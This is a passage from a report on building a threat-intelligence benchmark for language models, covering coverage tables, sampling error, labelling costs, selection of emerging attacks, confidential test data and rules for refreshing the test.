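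The defenders a benchmark is meant for affect which tasks it should include, as well as which attacks. Sleeba and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, look at police officers who are the first to arrive after a cyberattack and often know little about computers. An officer has to decide whether to disconnect a machine and which evidence to preserve. Switching the machine off can erase decryption keys from its memory, but some official advice on ransomware recommends an immediate shutdown. Other advice says to disconnect the machine from the network first. Sleeba and Nath conclude that current benchmarks don't test these decisions. A benchmark for the police would need questions in an officer's own words and reference answers that protect evidence for a trial.

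The association could also check its design by giving two teams the same claim and having each write questions for part of the test. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that scores on two independent tests of the same ability should correlate strongly. If they don't, the choice of material probably matters more than the association thought.

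### A worked coverage table

The association chooses five types of attack and four analyst tasks, which gives a table with 20 cells. Each incident supplies one question per task, so the questions in a cell come from different incidents and can count as independent.

The table below applies the earlier formula for sampling error to a model that gets half the answers right, the case with the largest error. The estimates of labelling effort use invented but plausible working times. Two analysts each spend three hours on an incident and answer all four questions independently. They disagree on half of the incidents, and a senior analyst spends two hours on each of those. Labelling therefore takes an average of seven analyst-hours per incident.

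| Incidents per attack type | Questions in total | Widest 95% interval in a cell | Labelling hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | ±20 points | 875 |
| 50 | 1,000 | ±14 points | 1,750 |
| 100 | 2,000 | ±10 points | 3,500 |
| 400 | 8,000 | ±5 points | 14,000 |

A minimum of 100 questions per cell seems a reasonable compromise. It requires 3,500 hours, or about two years' work for one person. That sample is large enough to distinguish a model that is usually right from one that is usually wrong, but too small to rank two models five points apart.

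The assumption that half the incidents need a senior analyst is close to the result in *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025). In that study, pairs of junior analysts decided which addresses, domains and files in 50 threat reports were malicious, and a senior analyst reviewed 24 of the reports because at least one label was in dispute. Questions about how an attack unfolded are harder, so more of them might need a senior analyst.

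Using one analyst would more than halve the cost, but the reference answers would then depend heavily on which analyst was chosen. Della Penna and colleagues had two annotators label a report about a suspected phishing campaign. One marked 22 passages and the other 19; they both marked 11 of the same passages and agreed on the label for eight of those. A single expert labelled all the reports in *AnnoCTR* (2024), and in a check by a second annotator, the two sets of techniques matched with an F1 score of only 54%. The second annotator had little time to train, so experienced pairs would probably agree more often. Das and colleagues also measured agreement on how the attackers, tools and victims in a report were related, which matters for reconstructing an attack, and found it was 0.62, slightly lower than for ATT&CK labels.

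### Separate scores and untested cells

Here are invented results for one model, in per cent, with 100 questions in each tested cell:

| Attack type | Judge urgency | Find the entry route | Reconstruct the attack | Recommend a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Stolen credentials | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Phishing, with or without AI | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
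| Supply-chain compromise | 60 | 40 | untested | 50 |
| Attack on an AI system | 60 | 50 | untested | untested |

The model averages 69% across the 17 tested cells. A firm that saw only this average would not know that the model finds the entry route in 90% of attacks that exploit software flaws but only 40% of supply-chain compromises. Sampling error can't explain this gap. A firm that knew both rates could sensibly use the model for software-flaw attacks and call in a specialist for supply-chain compromises.

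The three empty cells should be marked "untested" because any number in them would mislead. Counting them as zero lowers the average to 59% and treats missing evidence as failure. Leaving them out without comment keeps the average at 69% but would reward the makers for dropping whatever is hard to test. If every cell has equal weight, the true average could be anywhere from 59% to 74%, before accounting for sampling error.

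A cell with only a few questions is nearly as uninformative as an empty one. With eight questions, the interval around its score is about ±35 points. One remedy is to combine small cells. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with the ATT&CK techniques in 150 full-length reports. Of the 125 techniques, 66 appeared in fewer than five reports, too few to score one by one. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o averaged an F1 score of 58% per report. Its average was 63% for techniques in more than 20 reports but only 31% for the 66 rare ones. This combined score shows that the model has trouble with rare techniques, but not which ones.

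### Choosing emerging attacks

News coverage is a poor basis for choosing new attacks for a test, because companies publicise the attacks that make them look skilful. It is better to write down the selection criteria before looking at candidate attacks.

For a test of how much AI could help attackers, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined Google's records of attempted AI misuse, a think tank's database of major incidents, and investigations by Mandiant, Google's security company. They prioritized attacks that were common, could do serious harm, and would become easier with AI. They arrived at seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker, and two ways of inserting malicious code into web applications.

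The data are much broader than press reports, but the seven resulting types would not work as the rows of a coverage table. They overlap, since a phishing email can deliver malware that exploits an unknown flaw, and they omit supply-chain compromise. Rodriguez and colleagues also don't explain how they weighed the three criteria against each other, so another team couldn't repeat the selection.

A separate part of their study suggests that it deserves its own row. Ten Google experts estimated what it would cost to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks, including the one on SolarWinds. The last phase, in which attackers pursue their final goal, was a major expense in five of them, at an average of $525,000, or $16,500 without SolarWinds.

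The final test consisted of 50 offensive challenges from a private collection, each requiring the model to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or evading its defences. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11. Success is easier to verify here than in a threat intelligence test, because finding the text proves it, whereas the reference answer to "How did the intruder get in?" is only as good as the investigation behind it. But the two tests measure different abilities, and a model could be good at breaking into servers and bad at working out from incomplete logs how someone else did it. Selecting an attack type also doesn't guarantee that the test will include questions about it. Phishing is one of the seven types selected, yet none of the kinds of challenge that the researchers describe involves deceiving a person.

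The criterion about AI also needs to change for an intelligence test, to whether an attack alters the evidence analysts see or the response they should recommend. AI-written invoices that look like the old ones can stay in the ordinary phishing row, but an AI that answers the victim's questions during the fraud needs new test questions. Another npm worm that spreads with stolen tokens is still a known attack, however many packages it infects. The TanStack attack would qualify as new because it needed no stolen npm token.

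The association could therefore include a new attack only if it has reached a real victim, someone can examine the evidence, and the attack changes the evidence or the response. One good source should be enough, since requiring two would exclude attacks that only one company investigated. If too many candidates qualify, half the places could go to the most harmful or fastest-growing attacks and the rest could be filled at random. The association should publish the rejected candidates with its reasons, and score the new attacks separately because they are not a random sample of all attacks.

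### Four ways to fill the cells

| Material | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| More public sources | Labelling and translation | Attacks that someone chose to publish |
| Records of attacks on AI systems | Completing sparse records | Research demonstrations and isolated prompts |
| Confidential incidents | Legal work, security and anonymisation | Organisations willing to share |
| Simulated incidents | Building the systems and attacks | Attacks the designers already understand |

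Public sources are the easiest place to start, especially reports in languages that existing benchmarks ignore. But common quality filters can undo much of the gain. *Revealing the True Indicators* began with 500 reports and kept 50 that appeared on two platforms, had fewer than 30 pages and contained more than five possible indicators. That is sensible for a test of extracting indicators. In a broader benchmark, the last rule would remove a fraud that consisted of one phone call and a bank transfer. (Phishing datasets and malicious-package databases can supply some of the missing cases, with the limitations described earlier.)

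Records of attacks on AI systems need different fields from a CVE entry, which has no obvious place for the data a model was trained on or the instructions hidden in a document it read. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest new indicators of compromise, such as suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts. They also describe a classification that records whether the weakness arose in development, training or use, which qualities of the system it affected, and how much control the attacker gained. A record used in an analyst's test would also need the model's version, its permissions and a log of what it did.

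Existing collections contain little of this. The AI Vulnerability Database doesn't cover systems in use, and one of its ten reports describes a defect rather than an attack. In that report, a model's output for the same neutral sentence changed with the country named in it. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for the attacker's intent and the type of failure, but contributors rarely fill them in. Collections of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, are larger but vary in quality. A security company cited by Krawczyk and colleagues recommends one with 5,000 labelled examples and advises against another with 602,000 unlabelled ones. Good examples could test whether a model can detect a malicious instruction, but not whether it can reconstruct an incident, because nobody recorded what happened next.

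Data on confidential incidents would fill the most important gap, since many attacks never become public. Firms are unlikely to give their files to an AI company, but they might give them to a neutral tester. NIST has begun to offer such a service through its AI Technology Evaluation programme. In the programme's July 2026 road map, NIST (2026) invites organisations to submit unpublished datasets with a task, and developers to submit models. NIST runs the tests, keeps the data private, and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

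The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots, genomics and video events. NIST will choose early datasets partly by how easy they are to add, which would favour tidy records over the messy files of a real intrusion. Participation is voluntary, so firms with something embarrassing to hide and developers who expect a poor score may stay away. Anonymising the files may remove useful clues, such as the victim's industry. Secrecy makes mistakes like the CyberSOCEval bug harder for outsiders to find, so a trusted tester should publish its scoring code and sample questions, and let an independent auditor see the rest.

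Simulations suit attacks whose evidence nobody can collect in one place. A team could simulate a package registry, a code host, a supplier and a victim, and know exactly what happened in each. It could also let a model advise a simulated employee while an AI attacker replies to each message. The first simulation takes a lot of work to build, but the team can then make new versions easily by changing names, dates and details.

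Those versions add less evidence than they seem to. If each simulation has *m* versions and results on two versions of the same one have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ten simulations, ten versions of each and a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same simulation, the 100 questions provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval grows from ±10 to ±23 points. Money is usually better spent on an eleventh simulation than on more versions of the first ten.

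For the manufacturers, the best mixture is probably confidential incidents for common attacks, plus simulations for supply-chain compromises and live phishing conversations. Fewer than 100 attacks on AI systems at such firms may have been documented worldwide. If so, the association could widen the claim for the row on AI-system attacks to all industries and countries, or leave some of that row's cells untested.

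### Rules for refreshing the test

New questions matter because old scores gradually become less informative. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets with dated questions. Two of the datasets were larger versions of CTIBench's vulnerability tasks, built with AthenaBench's filters and containing up to nine years of NVD records. Across all 12, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did.

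The association need not discard its old questions every year. The NVD datasets have more than 10,000 questions a year, but a cell with only 20 new incidents has a confidence interval of ±22 points, wide enough to hide most real changes. Recent results are useful for the test as a whole, but individual cells need several years of data.

With 500 incidents to start, the association could follow these rules:

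- Publish a random half, so that developers can inspect the questions and report mistakes.
- Keep the other half secret and unchanged, and use it to compare models from different years.
- Add 100 incidents a year, or 20 for each type of attack, with the date on which someone discovered each attack. At seven hours per incident, this takes 700 hours.
- Keep the new incidents secret for a year before publishing them.
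- Record the version of ATT&CK, the date of every database copy, and the versions of the model, prompt and scoring program.
- Store the models' answers, so that the association can mark them again if a reference answer changes.

Comparing the public and secret halves also helps detect contamination. Because the association splits the incidents at random, a model that hasn't learned the public ones should score about the same on both halves. But with 250 incidents in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about nine points. In a single cell with 50 questions in each half, the gap could reach 20 points. The comparison can therefore reveal widespread memorisation but not a small advantage on one type of attack.

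Keeping questions secret is also difficult when a model runs on its developer's computers, because every test sends the questions there. The tester needs either a copy of the model or a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions.

Records of versions and scoring programs matter because the audit described earlier found that the scoring program can greatly change a model's score. NIST has drafted general guidance on running benchmarks, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

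### Cost, unlike skills and help for attackers

The most obvious objection to such a test is its cost. At $100 an hour, the labels alone would come to $350,000. A program can turn NVD records into thousands of questions almost for free, but many of them measure the same few abilities. Bean and colleagues argue that a small, well-sampled set can support a claim better than a larger one, and it also costs less to run.

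Some of the labelling could take less time. In *Revealing the True Indicators*, analysts needed 43% less time per report when an AI suggested the labels. A similar reduction on the first two readings would cut the 3,500 hours to about 2,200. The number of disputed reports also fell, from 15 of 25 to 9 of 25, but the analysts may have just followed the AI's labels. If the association uses this method, it should have people label a random sample without help, and should not take the suggestions from a model it plans to test. Statistical models that estimate how hard each question is can also narrow the error margins, according to NIST, but they need extra assumptions and can't supply evidence for an empty cell.

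A broad test can reasonably cover unlike skills, but readers shouldn't rely on its average score, because judging urgency and reconstructing an attack may have little in common. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST framework with the same approach, in which organisations assemble their own assessment from a set of separate events. A hospital and a manufacturer could use many of the same cells but give them different weights.

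Separate scores make selective reporting easier. Comparing two equally good models in 20 cells will, on average, produce one statistically significant difference by chance, and a company could advertise that one. The association should therefore publish all 20 results together and fix the weights for its average in advance.

The strongest objection to a broad test is that it might help attackers. Most of its material would describe attacks that have already happened, so criminals would learn less from it than from a collection of offensive challenges. But they could misuse a simulator that conducts convincing phishing conversations, or a detailed list of attacks that a popular security product misses. The tester can keep the simulator private, remove working malicious code, and tell the product's maker about a specific weakness before publishing it. Results for broad types of attack, such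 as a score of 40% on finding the entry route in supply-chain compromises, give attackers little practical help, and firms need them to decide when to call in a human expert.
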